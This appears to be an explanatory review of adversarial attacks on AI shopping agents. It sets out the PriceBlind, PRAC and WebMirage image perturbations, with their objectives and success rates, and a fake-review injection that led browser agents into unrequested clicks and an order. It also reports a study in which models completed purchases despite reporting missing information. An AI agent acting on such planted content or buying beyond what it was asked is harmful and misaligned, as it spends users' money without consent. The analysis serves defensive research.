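# Adversarial attacks on vision-language shopping agents and the reliability of their stated reasoning

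## How a shopping agent sees a page, chooses and gives reasons

A shopping agent is a program that reads web pages, chooses products and clicks on behalf of a user. It relies on a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text. The user types a request such as "buy the cheapest coffee machine", and the agent works through a shop's pages until it has placed the order or needs the user's approval. Because the model receives product pictures along with titles and prices, a seller can influence what the agent buys by altering a picture. Researchers call a deliberate alteration like this an adversarial attack. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (Qian and Kang, 2026) describes one such attack, PriceBlind, which makes barely visible changes to the picture of an expensive item. Agents often selected that item despite an instruction to buy the cheapest.

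When these agents click on a product, they usually also write a sentence or two explaining why it fits the request. Researchers disagree on whether these explanations can help a buyer or an engineer find out what went wrong in a bad purchase. The answer depends partly on when in the process the agent writes the explanation and when a picture can affect the result.

### From the page to the click

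*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-stage loop that modern web agents share. Suppose an agent has searched a shop's site for "coffee machine" and received a grid of listings.

The agent's software first takes a screenshot and lists everything on the page that a user could click or type into. Each entry has a label, usually a number, and a short description. For example, 3 might be the search box, 17 an espresso machine at $499 and 21 a drip coffee maker at $39. Some agents draw these numbers onto the screenshot as tags. Others extract the list from the DOM, the tree of elements that a browser builds from a page's HTML, and pass it to the model as text. Han and colleagues point out that the model still needs the screenshot to tell similar entries apart on a page full of pictures.

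The model receives the user's request, the screenshot and the list, and produces free text, such as a recommendation to "Click [21]" because that machine costs least. Ordinary software then searches the text for a command in the expected format, keeps "Click [21]" and discards the explanation. The agent finds the element numbered 21 and clicks it. The product page loads, and the process repeats with a new screenshot and list at each step, from "add to basket" to the checkout.

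The numbers can change. If the shop reorders its results or an advertisement pushes the grid down, the coffee maker that was 21 may become 9. An attacker who wants a particular listing clicked therefore gains little by pushing the model towards a fixed number. Some agents have the model give a position on the screen instead of a number, and Qian and Kang tested commercial models in this form.

"Buy the cheapest" takes several steps inside this loop. The agent has to find all the machines, read their prices, compare the figures and click the item with the lowest. A price can reach the model by different routes:

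- As pixels. The digits are part of the screenshot, and the model has to recognise "$39" in the same way as it recognises a glass jug.
- As text from separate software. An optical character recognition (OCR) program converts lettering in the image into characters, which the model then receives as text.
- As page code. The agent copies the price from the HTML, with no image processing at all.

*Mind the Web* (2025) sorts web agents into those that parse the DOM, those that analyse screenshots, and hybrids of the two. How an agent reads a page determines what a doctored image can affect. If it reads a $499 price from the page code, changing the image won't alter that price. The agent may still make the wrong choice if the model gives the price too little weight relative to the rest of its input.

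### Patches, embeddings and attention

A neural network computes with numbers, so the agent must first convert the screenshot into numbers. It usually does this with an image encoder such as CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021 and many open vision-language models reuse. A common version of CLIP takes an image of 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into 576 patches of 14 by 14 pixels each. A price tag may cover only one or two patches, while the photograph beside it covers dozens. The encoder turns each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers (1,024 in this version) that represents what the patch shows. Another small network then converts these embeddings into the format that the language model uses for words, so the model can process patches and words together as one input.

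Single entries in an embedding mean little to a human reader, but distances between embeddings are informative. OpenAI trained CLIP on pictures with their captions so that a picture and a fitting text receive similar embeddings. The standard measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The dot product *a* · *b* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and |*a*| is the length of *a*. A value near 1 means the lists point the same way. Two photographs of plain plastic coffee makers would normally score higher with each other than either would with a photograph of a chrome espresso machine. An attacker who can shift the chrome machine's embedding can change which products the model treats as similar to it, while its photograph looks the same to a person.

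The language model combines the positions in its input through attention. When it computes one position, say the point at which it is about to write a number after "Click", it gives every earlier position a weight:

*w*ᵢ = exp(*q* · *k*ᵢ / √*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*)

Here *q* (the query) is a list of numbers computed from the current position, *k*ᵢ (the key) is a list computed from position *i*, and *d* is the length of each list. The weights add up to 1, and the model mixes information from all positions in proportion to their weights.

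Because the weights share a fixed total, increasing the weight on one position reduces the weight left for the others. Suppose there are only three positions, the product picture, the price text and the rest of the page, with scores *q* · *k* / √*d* of 2, 2 and 1. The picture and price each get a weight of 0.42, and the rest gets 0.16. If a change to the picture raises its score from 2 to 3, its weight rises to 0.67 and the weight of the price text falls to 0.24, even though the price text is unchanged. A real model repeats this calculation in dozens of layers, with many sets of weights in each, so no single weight determines what it writes.

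### What an attacker can change

A digital picture stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for the brightness of red, green and blue. An adversarial perturbation is a small, computed change to these numbers, meant to change a model's output. The attacker chooses a perturbation budget, the most by which any one value may move. Under a budget of 8/255, the usual one in Qian and Kang's work, a steel-grey pixel with the values (180, 180, 185) may end up anywhere between (172, 172, 177) and (188, 188, 193). That is a shift of at most about 3% of the brightness range. In symbols, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and *δ* standing for the list of changes:

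‖*δ*‖∞ ≤ 8/255

The expression on the left denotes the largest single change in the list.

Changes this small can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A thumbnail of 200 by 200 pixels holds 120,000 values. Suppose that changing any one value by one brightness level moves the model's score for a listing by 0.0001, with some values needing to go up to raise the score and others down. Changing every value by 8 levels in random directions would shift the score by only about 0.3, because most of the changes would cancel out. Moving each value in its favourable direction would shift it by 96. Real networks are less orderly and the gap is smaller, but attackers use the same principle. They compute which direction for each pixel value makes the output they want more likely, take a small step that way, trim any change that exceeds the budget, and repeat.

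Computing the perturbation requires access to the model's internal numbers, and an attack that uses this access is called a white-box attack. Companies such as OpenAI and Google keep the internals of their main commercial models private. An attacker can still compute the perturbation on an open model and try it on a closed one, which researchers call transfer.

A seller on a marketplace controls its own product picture but not the site's code, its rivals' listings, the user's request or the agent's software. Han and colleagues hold their attacker to these limits during the test, though they allow full access to the agent's code and model beforehand. The seller also has to finish the picture before anyone searches, without knowing where on the page it will appear or which products will surround it.

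Attackers can also use text, because anyone with an account can usually post a review, and the agent reads reviews as part of the page. In *Agent Data Injection*, Choi reports that a team at Seoul National University planted one fake product review on a shopping page and got three browser agents (Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser) to click buttons the user had not asked them to click. Claude for Chrome, asked to summarise the reviews, ended up ordering a product. The attack still worked on Claude Opus 4.8, which was among the latest models when Choi wrote.

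The team's paper, *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), traces the weakness to the list of page elements. All three agents numbered the elements in sequence (ref_1, ref_2, ref_3), so an attacker could predict the labels and plant fake ones, which the model treated as part of the page's own structure. Claude for Chrome asked the user to confirm each click, but its message didn't identify the element or explain why the agent intended to click it, so users could not tell a hijacked click from a normal one. This kind of attack leaves text on the page that a filter or a suspicious reader might find, whereas an attack that perturbs an image adds no text.

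### Three kinds of text that people call reasoning

An agent's "reasoning" can refer to different texts. Many models write out intermediate steps before they name an action, for example "The machines cost $499, $39 and $64. The lowest price is $39, so click 21." A language model produces its output one piece at a time, and each piece depends on those before it, so steps written before the command can influence it. Finding out whether they did requires a test.

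Text written after the command, by contrast, cannot have caused it. In the sample output that Han and colleagues print, the model writes "Click [21]" and only then continues with "because", so the number is already there when the explanation begins. The explanation can still be accurate, because the same internal computation may have shaped both. The same applies to the agent's answer when a user asks the next day why it bought this machine.

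The user often sees neither of these texts, only a summary, such as a condensed version of longer reasoning or an approval request that separate software assembles. The summary can describe the order correctly but omit why the agent chose the product.

From here on, "rationale" means the reasons an agent states for a choice, whether before or after making it. A rationale is plausible if it sounds right to a person, and faithful if it reports what drove the choice. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to assess such criteria separately when evaluating explanations of language models.

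A rationale can be plausible but unfaithful even when everything it says is true. Suppose an agent tends to click whichever listing is at the top left of the page. One day that listing is a $39 coffee maker, which is also the cheapest, and the agent clicks it and writes that it chose the cheapest machine. This rationale is true and plausible, but it is unfaithful because the agent chose the machine for its position rather than its price. It is a post-hoc rationalisation, which justifies a choice without describing what produced it. If the agent had written that it picked the machine for its position, the rationale would have been faithful but implausible to most buyers.

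To test an agent's claim that it chose a listing for its price, we can swap the prices of two listings and run the agent again. If it really goes by price, its choice will change. Reading the stated reason more closely cannot show whether it is true. This test is a causal intervention, which means changing something in a model's input or inside the model to see whether the output changes. The result can be a matter of degree. For example, the choice might follow the price on 70 of 100 rearranged pages and the position on the other 30. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for this kind of graded judgement because a strict yes-or-no standard of faithfulness may be unrealistic.

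### Shopping agents in use in autumn 2026

Meta opened its agent Muse to iPhone and Android users in the United States on 8 September 2026. Schenck's *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (2026) reports that Muse runs in a private virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), and that a separate agent called Sentinel helps keep it from doing anything online that the user has not approved. CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* (2026) reported that it was at the top of Apple's App Store later that month.

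On 13 November OpenAI added ChatGPT Wallet, a payment service for its "dots" agents, initially only for ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. The buyer sees the items, the total and the card, then approves each purchase with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*). OpenAI expects users to eventually let the agents make purchases on their own, within limits on spending, category or period.

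Shops differ on whether to admit AI shopping agents and on what terms. Amazon blocked Muse, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Shopify, whose software runs many independent online shops, let it in (Goswami, 2026, *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*). Walmart planned "Agent Profiles" for November, which would let customers either cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200 or approve every order. Home Depot will admit agents that identify both themselves and the customer behind them (PYMNTS, 2026, *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers*).

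These products do not all read shop pages in the same way. The Seoul team found that Claude for Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser all use a text version of the page with numbered elements, and that Antigravity also uses screen coordinates. According to Manic (2026), in *Meta Published 2 Documents About Muse And Only One Mentions Attacks*, Muse visits websites as the user's own activity, so it loads pages that shops designed for human viewers. Outsiders cannot easily establish how much Muse and dots rely on screenshots when they choose a product, and results from screenshot-based agents may not fully apply to them.

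Agents can also get product data from merchants without reading the page. OpenAI advises businesses to upload product feeds, which are structured files of titles, prices and stock. Shopify lets agents search a catalogue that it says holds more than a billion products (EconoTimes, *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents*). It has also extended WebMCP, a set of functions that a website offers to agents in the browser, to the checkout, where the buyer confirms the order before the agent places it (Southern, 2026, *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents*). An agent that gets a price from a feed doesn't have to read it from an image. But only 15% of merchants have product data ready for agents, according to PYMNTS, which suggests that agents will still rely on ordinary web pages for most shops for some time.

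Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, cite a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase alone. Their experiments give some support to that caution. They told sixteen models that the user had delegated the purchase and preferred not to be disturbed, then asked each for an action and an assessment of the product information. Models went ahead with purchases even when they reported that necessary information was missing. This mismatch between stated assessment and action occurred without any tampering with pictures or reviews.

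## How an altered product picture makes an agent ignore the price

PriceBlind changes only the photograph of the expensive product. The price next to it still reads $499, and the title, the competing listings and the user's request are unchanged, so the agent has all the information it needs to find the cheapest item. In Qian and Kang's main test, the altered photograph still led agents to click the expensive item on about four pages out of five.

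The model can misread the price even when the digits are unchanged. In an image encoder such as CLIP, each patch's embedding depends partly on the other patches, so a change to the photograph can affect how the model represents the price tag beside it. When the agent buys the wrong item, the model may have misread the price or matched it to the wrong product. It may also have read the price correctly but given it too little weight, which is the explanation Qian and Kang favour.

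### What the seller has to know

The attacker is again a merchant who controls only their own product picture. Computing the perturbation with open models takes about 45 seconds per picture on one data-centre graphics chip, so the computation is hardly an obstacle.

The page layout is a bigger problem for the merchant. Part of the attack pushes the agent to click at a particular position on the screen, so the merchant has to know where its product will appear. Qian and Kang assume the attacker has the same screenshot that the agent later receives, or equally reliable knowledge of the layout. They acknowledge that this setting is "stronger than pure offline merchant upload". Products on a live shop keep moving around, so Han and colleagues compute their perturbations over many rearranged versions of a page. PriceBlind's success rates don't account for these layout changes, and a seller who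 has to guess the layout could do considerably worse.

### The two terms of the objective

PriceBlind's algorithm looks for the pixel changes *δ* that make this sum as small as possible, within a budget of 8/255:

*L*(*δ*) = *L*_action(*δ*) + *λ* · *L*_dec(*δ*)

Each *L* is a loss, a number that falls as the result gets closer to what the attacker wants. The number *λ* sets how much the second loss counts relative to the first.

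The action loss concerns the click. The model writes its answer as a position on the screen, and the loss measures how unlikely it is to write the position of the expensive item:

*L*_action(*δ*) = − Σₘ *w*ₘ log *P*ₘ(*y* | *S* + *δ*, *T*)

Here *y* is the text of a click on the expensive item, *S* + *δ* is the screenshot with the altered photograph, and *T* is the user's request. *P*ₘ is the probability that model *m* assigns to that click, and *w*ₘ is the weight the attacker gives to that model. A model's term is 3.9 if the probability of the click is 2%, and 0.2 if it is 80%. The formula doesn't include prices, and an attacker could use the same loss to steer an agent to an advertisement or a "log out" button.

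According to Qian and Kang, an attack with this loss alone often fails because the agent still reads the price. They therefore add a decoupling loss, which is meant to weaken the connection between a luxurious look and a high price:

*L*_dec(*δ*) = Σₘ [1 − cos(*a*ₘ, *c*ₘ) + *β* cos(*a*ₘ, *o*ₘ)]

Here *a*ₘ is model *m*'s embedding of the altered photograph, *o*ₘ is its embedding of the original, and *c*ₘ is the average of its embeddings of 500 cheap products. The loss falls as the altered photograph's embedding moves towards that average and away from the original's. Qian and Kang set *β* to 0.5, so similarity to the average counts twice as much as similarity to the original. Suppose an espresso machine's unaltered photograph has a similarity of 0.5 to the average and 1 to the original. The loss is then 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If the attack raises the first similarity to 0.7 and lowers the second to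 0.6, the loss drops to 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

The cheap products, all under $20, are 150 office supplies such as pens and notebooks, 150 pieces of basic kitchenware, and 200 household items such as storage boxes. Most of the photographs have simple backgrounds and show generic, often plastic goods. Their average embedding therefore reflects more than a low price, and a watch whose embedding moves towards it may come to seem plainer, more plastic or simply less like a watch. Qian and Kang do not say that the attack literally makes a luxury item look cheap to the model. But they report no run with a different average, such as one computed from expensive products in equally plain photographs. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether cheapness matters or whether any large move away from the original embedding would have the same effect.

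A seller could also compute the decoupling loss without knowing the user's request or where the product will appear on the page, because the loss depends only on the photograph.

### Why the attack uses more than one model

A merchant doesn't know which model a shopper's agent runs on, and a perturbation computed on one open model tends to rely on quirks that other models may not share. Qian and Kang therefore add up both losses over two open models, Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.6, which they call surrogates because they stand in for the agent's unknown model. Pixel changes that help the attack on one surrogate but hurt it on the other largely cancel out of the sum, which leaves changes that help on both and so have a better chance of working on a third model.

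For the same purpose, the algorithm slightly resizes and pads the screenshot before some of its steps, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on one exact view. It also carries over part of the direction of earlier steps, so that quirks in the latest calculation affect it less.

The results on GPT-4o suggest that two surrogates work much better than one. Perturbations computed on Qwen-VL alone succeeded on 13% of pages, and those computed on LLaVA alone on 16%. Including both models in the sum raised the rate to 41%, while a third and a fourth surrogate each added only two points. Qian and Kang infer that two strong surrogates capture most of what CLIP-based models have in common. That may be right, but OpenAI has not disclosed how GPT-4o encodes images, so its resemblance to CLIP is a guess.

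### The test and its results

Qian and Kang built E-ShopBench, a benchmark with 200 simulated pages in the style of Amazon, eBay and Taobao. Each page has one item for $10 to $50 and another for $200 to $2,000, and the user asks for the cheapest. The expensive item costs at least four times as much as the other, so the comparison is easy, and the agents rarely got it wrong on unaltered pages.

The main test is white-box, because the agents ran on the models that served as surrogates. One of them was Mobile-Agent-v2, a program for operating a phone, with Qwen-VL-Chat as its model. The other was AppAgent, a similar program, with LLaVA-1.6. Both setups differ from the agents as their developers described them:

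- Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Mobile-Agent-v2*, used GPT-4V to choose actions and a separate text recogniser to read the screen. Qian and Kang do not report whether that recogniser stayed in place. If it did, the model received the correct price as text and still chose wrongly, which would make the result more striking.
- Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *AppAgent*, had GPT-4 tap numbered elements because it was poor at giving exact screen positions. Without any reference documents, this change and other simplified actions raised its success rate from 2.2% to 48.9% of tasks. The action loss targets screen positions, and Qian and Kang do not explain how they adapted it to numbered elements.

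The results are therefore best read as findings about two open models inside agent software, and may not apply to either agent in its original form.

This table gives the percentage of pages on which each system chose the expensive item:

| Page | Mobile-Agent-v2 | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Random noise of the same size | 7 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
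| Visible "Best Deal" label | 32 | 19 | 15 | 13 |
| Pop-up | 45 | 22 | 20 | 18 |
| PriceBlind, computed on Qwen-VL only | 76 | 13 | 11 | 9 |
| PriceBlind, computed on both surrogates | 82 | 41 | 39 | 35 |

AppAgent chose the expensive item on 79% of the altered pages and 4% of the unaltered ones. Random noise within the same size limit had almost no effect on Mobile-Agent-v2, so the effect depends on the computed direction of the changes.

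On a page with two items, an agent that ignored price would pick the expensive one about half the time. The white-box rates are far higher, so besides hiding the price from the model, PriceBlind must also make the altered item attractive, or at least make the agent more likely to click on it.

The rates for GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude are harder to interpret because they are below one half. A rate of 41% could mean that the picture drew GPT-4o to the expensive item on about two pages in five and had no effect on the rest. It could also mean that GPT-4o ignored the price on about four pages in five and picked roughly at random on those pages. Testing pages with three or more items would help separate these possibilities. The three models' rates are too close to rank, since sampling error on 200 pages is around seven percentage points either way.

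The test on these closed models also covers only a single turn, in which the model received one screenshot and one instruction and answered with a position. A working agent would see the price again at each later step and might notice the mistake, although the altered photograph would probably appear again too. All three models date from 2024, and the surrogates are about as old or older, so we can't infer from the results how often the attack would work on the models that agents use at the end of 2026.

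Even against these three older models, PriceBlind's computed perturbation did worse in every case than a visible "Best Deal" label when Qwen-VL was the only surrogate. The label requires no access to any model, but a shopper or the marketplace can see it.

### How much of the effect depends on price

Qian and Kang also ran an ablation, removing parts of the method to see what each contributes. On Mobile-Agent-v2, the agent chose the expensive item on 45% of pages with the action loss alone, 39% with the decoupling loss alone, and 82% with both. Qian and Kang attribute 52% of the total increase over unaltered pages to the action loss and 45% to the decoupling loss, which leaves a few per cent for their interaction.

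By this accounting, about half of the effect can be explained without reference to price. The action loss pushes the model to output a certain position, and would do so just as strongly if the user had asked for the blue item. Attributing the whole 82% to a failure to respect prices therefore overstates the role of price. Much of it is ordinary click hijacking, in a test where the wrong click happens to be the expensive one.

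The split between the two losses depends on the scale, so it shouldn't be taken too literally. In percentage points, their contributions almost exactly add up. If each loss succeeded independently of the other on every page, the combination would reach about 66%, below the actual 82%, so the two seem to reinforce each other. Measured in odds, however, the combination is weaker than expected from the separate effects. The odds of choosing the expensive item on unaltered pages are 1 to 24. The action loss alone multiplies them by about 20 and the decoupling loss alone by about 15. Multiplying by both would give a rate of about 93%, well above 82%. This shortfall would make sense, because both losses share the same small pixel budget.

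The 39% for the decoupling loss is better evidence that appearance can interfere with price. That loss uses neither the request nor the click, yet it made the agent choose the expensive item about ten times as often as on unaltered pages. But the result is hard to interpret because each page has only two items. Either the plainer-looking embedding made the agent see the item as a bargain on about a third of the pages, or the agent failed to compare the prices on about three quarters of them and then chose at random. The first would fit Qian and Kang's explanation well, while the second would be a more general failure that moving the embedding towards a quite different average might also cause.

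A separate comparison in the same paper makes the price term look less important. Qian and Kang ran several general attack methods on E-ShopBench, none of which has a term for price, and these reached between 65% and 76% on the white-box agent. The two standard techniques that PriceBlind's own algorithm combines were among them, at 65% and 69%. PriceBlind without its decoupling loss uses the same techniques but got only 45%. The paper doesn't state what objective the general attacks optimised, so the reason for the gap is unclear. With the decoupling loss, PriceBlind scores 37 points higher than without it, but only 6 points higher than the best general attack, a difference that could be chance with 200 pages.

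Details of the optimisation matter about as much as some of these larger differences. The white-box rate fell to 69% without the momentum from earlier steps and to 71% without the resizing. The weight *λ* of the decoupling loss had a broad optimum, with the rate rising from 72% at a weight of 0.5 to 82% at both 1.5 and 2. At 3 the rate fell to 79%, and the changes to the picture exceeded the limit that Qian and Kang set for perceptible difference.

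### Other image encoders

Qian and Kang tried the attack on models with other image encoders in what they call a preliminary probe. The rate was 52% with EVA-CLIP, 45% with SigLIP and 39% with InternViT, compared with 82% for the CLIP reference. The attack's effect depends partly on which encoder the agent uses, and it would be much weaker if the seller chose the wrong surrogates.

Their suggestion that the attack transfers because all CLIP-based models share a similar embedding geometry is hard to accept, since EVA-CLIP belongs to the CLIP family and the rate still dropped by 30 points. The 82% reference figure is also in doubt. The probe lists it under CLIP ViT-L/14, but it is the same figure as for Mobile-Agent-v2 running on Qwen-VL-Chat. According to *Qwen-VL* (2023), that model family uses a larger encoder, OpenCLIP's ViT-bigG. Either the label is wrong or the figure comes from another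 setup, and in both cases the drop may reflect other differences between the models as well as the encoder.

### Does the picture dominate the price?

Qian and Kang call the failure Visual Dominance Hallucination. They mean that a model gives the manipulated look of a product priority over price text that it has read correctly. To explain how this could happen, they use the attention formula. Suppose the attack changes the key of the picture by Δ and leaves the query *q* and the key of the price text as they were. The picture's weight relative to the price's then grows by a factor of

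exp(*q* · Δ / √*d*)

If the price starts with twice the picture's weight, for example, the picture's score has to rise by more than log 2, or about 0.69, for the picture to overtake it. This calculation is correct for a single layer, but in a real model the altered photograph also changes the query and the price's key in later layers, and Qian and Kang present the calculation as an intuition. They also measured attention weights in Qwen-VL and found a shift from price to picture, though such a shift can accompany a wrong choice without causing it.

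The agents followed the price on about 96% of unaltered pages, even though the luxurious photographs were visible. This is evidence against a standing preference for pictures over text, which the term "visual dominance" suggests. The term also fits poorly when the model reads the price from the screenshot, because the conflict is then between two areas of the same picture.

Research on conflicts between text and images does not show a general preference for images either. *Words or Vision* (2025) tested ten vision-language models on visual tasks with misleading text and found a "blind faith in text". *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) found that the preference varies by model. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision leaned towards the image even when the question was about the caption. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, which are closely related to the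 models Qian and Kang attacked, followed the text on some of the datasets even when the question was about the image.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They gave four open models a question with a picture and a passage that supported different answers, then blurred the picture and scrambled words in the passage by varying amounts. A simple formula predicted most of the variation in the models' preferences:

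*s* = *β*_T *e*_T + *β*_V *e*_V + *π*₀

Here *s* is the logarithm of the odds that the model chooses the text's answer over the picture's. *e*_T and *e*_V are the strength of the evidence from the text and the picture, the *β*s are the weights the model gives each, and *π*₀ is the model's bias before it receives either. The formula explained 80% to 86% of the variation for three models and 69% for the fourth, on combinations of blur and scrambling that the researchers had not used to fit it. A rule in which the model follows whichever source gives it more confidence did clearly worse.

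Two of the models, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V, gave visual evidence more weight than text. Despite this preference, their answers could follow the text, because a passage that states an answer outright is stronger evidence than a picture the model has to interpret.

The same reasoning applies to PriceBlind. Suppose a model gives pictures and text equal weight, and the price text favours the cheap item with a strength of 3. If nothing in the picture contradicts the text, the odds are about 20 to 1 for the cheap item. If an attacker alters the picture to add evidence with a strength of 4 for the expensive item, the odds become nearly 3 to 1 for that item instead. Barua and colleagues did not test adversarial perturbations or shopping pages, and their formula may not hold there. But it shows that a strong enough artificial signal would cause the wrong purchases without a visual bias, even in a model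 that favours text.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It tests newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with a method that, like the decoupling loss, moves a picture's embedding towards a chosen target. The method changed the models' advice on which of two watches to buy. The researchers also tested it on screenshots of two news articles, where the text answered the question. Altering only the photo, so that models would take the person for someone else, failed on every model they tried. Altering the whole screenshot, including the lettering, worked on some or most of the models, depending on the article, but failed if the question directed the model to what the article said.

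PriceBlind's setting resembles the failed version, with an altered photograph beside untouched text, and the request to "buy the cheapest" directs the model to that text. The outcomes may differ because newer models read text in images better, an ability that Zhang and colleagues suspect defeats the attack. Another possible reason is that they had no access to the models' internals and did not optimise for a particular answer, whereas the action loss does. Two articles are also a small sample. Still, the result makes it doubtful that a photograph generally overrides printed text, at least when an attack only changes what the photograph seems to show.

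Qian and Kang trace the problem to training data. A model trained on large collections of captioned web images, such as LAION-5B, learns to associate certain appearances with certain words. A chrome finish and dramatic lighting would suggest "premium", and a plain plastic body "budget". The decoupling loss would then exploit this pattern in the data by making the model's internal representation of an expensive product resemble that of a cheap one.

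Product pictures plausibly carry information about price. *Hedonic Prices and Quality Adjusted Price Indices Powered by AI* (2023) converted product descriptions and photographs into embeddings and trained a network to predict prices from them. The embeddings accounted for up to 90% of the variation in price, but that figure covers text and images together, and the image embeddings came from ResNet50, an older type of network, rather than from CLIP. Extracting the information also required a further network trained on actual prices, so a shopping agent's model may hold similar information without using it when it compares two price tags.

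*Words or Vision* suggests that the opposite tendency, excessive trust in text, may also come from training data, through an imbalance between pure text and image data. Both explanations may be true of different models, but the behaviour alone is not enough to establish either. Qian and Kang report no experiment testing theirs. One could test it by training two encoders on the same images, one with the original captions and one with captions stripped of words about price and quality, and checking whether the decoupling loss works less well on the second.

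## Other image attacks on product choice and how they fare on newer models

PriceBlind's action loss pushes the model towards a particular click, and its decoupling loss changes what the product seems to be. Other attacks use just one of these methods, or a third, drawing the model's attention to the picture. Several of them work well on models whose internals the attacker can inspect. Results on closed models conflict, so it is less clear what a seller could achieve against an agent running on a recent commercial model.

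### Drawing attention to one picture

*Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) describes PRAC, an attack that shifts a model's attention from the rest of the screenshot to one product picture. The attacker again controls a single picture, with a budget of 8/255, but doesn't know where the shop will place it or which products will surround it. Unlike an attack on the click, PRAC doesn't depend on the listing's number or screen position, because the model should attend to the same picture wherever it appears.

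Let *V* be all the patches of the screenshot and *P* the patches that cover the attacker's picture. While the model writes its answer, each attention head (one of the sets of weights in a layer) spreads weight over these patches. Writing Ψ(*X*) for the total weight on a set of patches *X*, PRAC looks for the pixel changes that make this average as large as possible:

average of log [Ψ(*P*) / Ψ(*V*)]

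The ratio is the picture's share of all attention to the page. If a page shows printed prices outside the picture, their patches count in *V* but not in *P*, so a higher ratio can mean less attention to the prices.

PRAC averages the logarithm of the picture's share of the page attention over many heads and many words of the answer, so it favours a broad rise over an extreme one in a few heads. For example, a perturbation that gives the picture 4% of the page attention in one head and 36% in another has the same average share as one that gives it 20% in both, but its average logarithm is lower (−2.1 compared with −1.6).

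To produce the answer text that the calculation needs, Seip and Hein let the model recommend a product freely, replace that product's name with the name of the attacker's product, and have the model complete the text. They use only the words that depend most on the screenshot, and only the attention heads that give the screenshot more than 5% of their attention. They require the perturbation to work at every position in the product grid, and they change one of the competing products every 50 steps.

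Seip and Hein tested PRAC in a simulated fashion shop with five products per page, using 40 attacked pictures and four open models: Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V, Kimi-VL and EvoCUA. With unaltered pictures, the agents selected the target product 20.7% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. PRAC raised this to 83.7%. With a direct attack on the output text, which made the model more likely to write a recommendation of the product, the rate was 61.1%.

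Agents had strong preferences that the clean average does not show. They often chose the first product in the row, and they favoured or avoided some products regardless of position. PRAC largely overrode the preference for the first position, and it tended to work better on products the agents already favoured.

As intended, the attack raised the picture's share of the attention to the screenshot from 6.4% to 21.2%, averaged over all heads and layers. Seip and Hein also ranked the five listings from most to least attention received. The chosen listing had an average rank between 1.4 and 2.2 on clean pages, depending on the model, and between 1.0 and 1.3 under attack. If choice were unrelated to attention, the average rank would be 3, not the 2.5 that the paper gives. The models therefore tended to choose listings that received more attention even without an attack, although the altered pixels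 also change other things inside the model besides its attention weights.

Halving PRAC's budget to 4/255 cut the selection rate from 98.6% to 60.3% in tests with 12 pictures on Qwen3-VL. Using a larger model gave limited protection. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL still chose the target in 72% to 80% of runs, depending on the agent's instructions, compared with 93% or more for the two smallest versions.

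A second test used an accommodation site with eight listings, each showing a price, a rating and a room type. Under the PRAC attack, agents chose the target listing 50.5% of the time, against 11.2% on clean pages. Qwen3-VL still chose it 89.4% of the time, but GLM-4.6V did so only 25.5% of the time. The extra information may have helped the agents resist the attack, but the pictures were also smaller and had more possible positions, so the drop from the first test can't be attributed to the extra information alone.

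### Aiming at the executed click

Han and colleagues target the agent's click command with a method they call WebMirage. Because listing numbers change from page to page, the method first finds the places that hold the same kind of item at a similar size, such as the cells of a product grid. It fills them with the attacker's picture and varying rivals, rebuilds the agent's numbered list for each arrangement, and updates the target command to match. The same perturbation might have to produce "Click [21]" for one arrangement and "Click [9]" for the next.

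Because the agent's software discards most of what the model writes, the method also traces the model's output through the agent's source code to find which parts reach the browser. Programmers call this dataflow analysis. WebMirage then optimises only those parts:

*L*(*δ*) = − (1/*K*) Σₖ log *P*(*y*ₖ | page, request, earlier text)

Here *y*₁ to *y*_K are the tokens (words or fragments of words) that determine the command. The loss doesn't depend on how likely the model is to write any particular explanation around them. Leaving out the explanation shortened the target from 88 tokens to 9.5 on average and raised the average success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%. The optimisation also converged in 441 rounds on average, but with the full text it had not converged after 1,500.

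The 91.9% success rate is an average over four agent set-ups and 2,250 tasks, on 13 public websites and a simulated shop. Han and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the browser carried out the click. They swapped the pictures inside their own browser, so no real shopper saw them. The best earlier method, Chameleon, averaged 17.4%. It trains the picture to make the agent issue one fixed command, which may point to a different product once the page changes. With one of the agents, SeeAct, 90.0% of attacked runs made the wrong click and 86.9% completed the resulting purchase, booking or selection of a service provider.

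Several choices in the test make these figures higher than a seller could expect:

- The researchers kept only tasks that the agent completed without an attack and in which it chose a different product. The clean rate is therefore zero by design, while PRAC's is about 20%.
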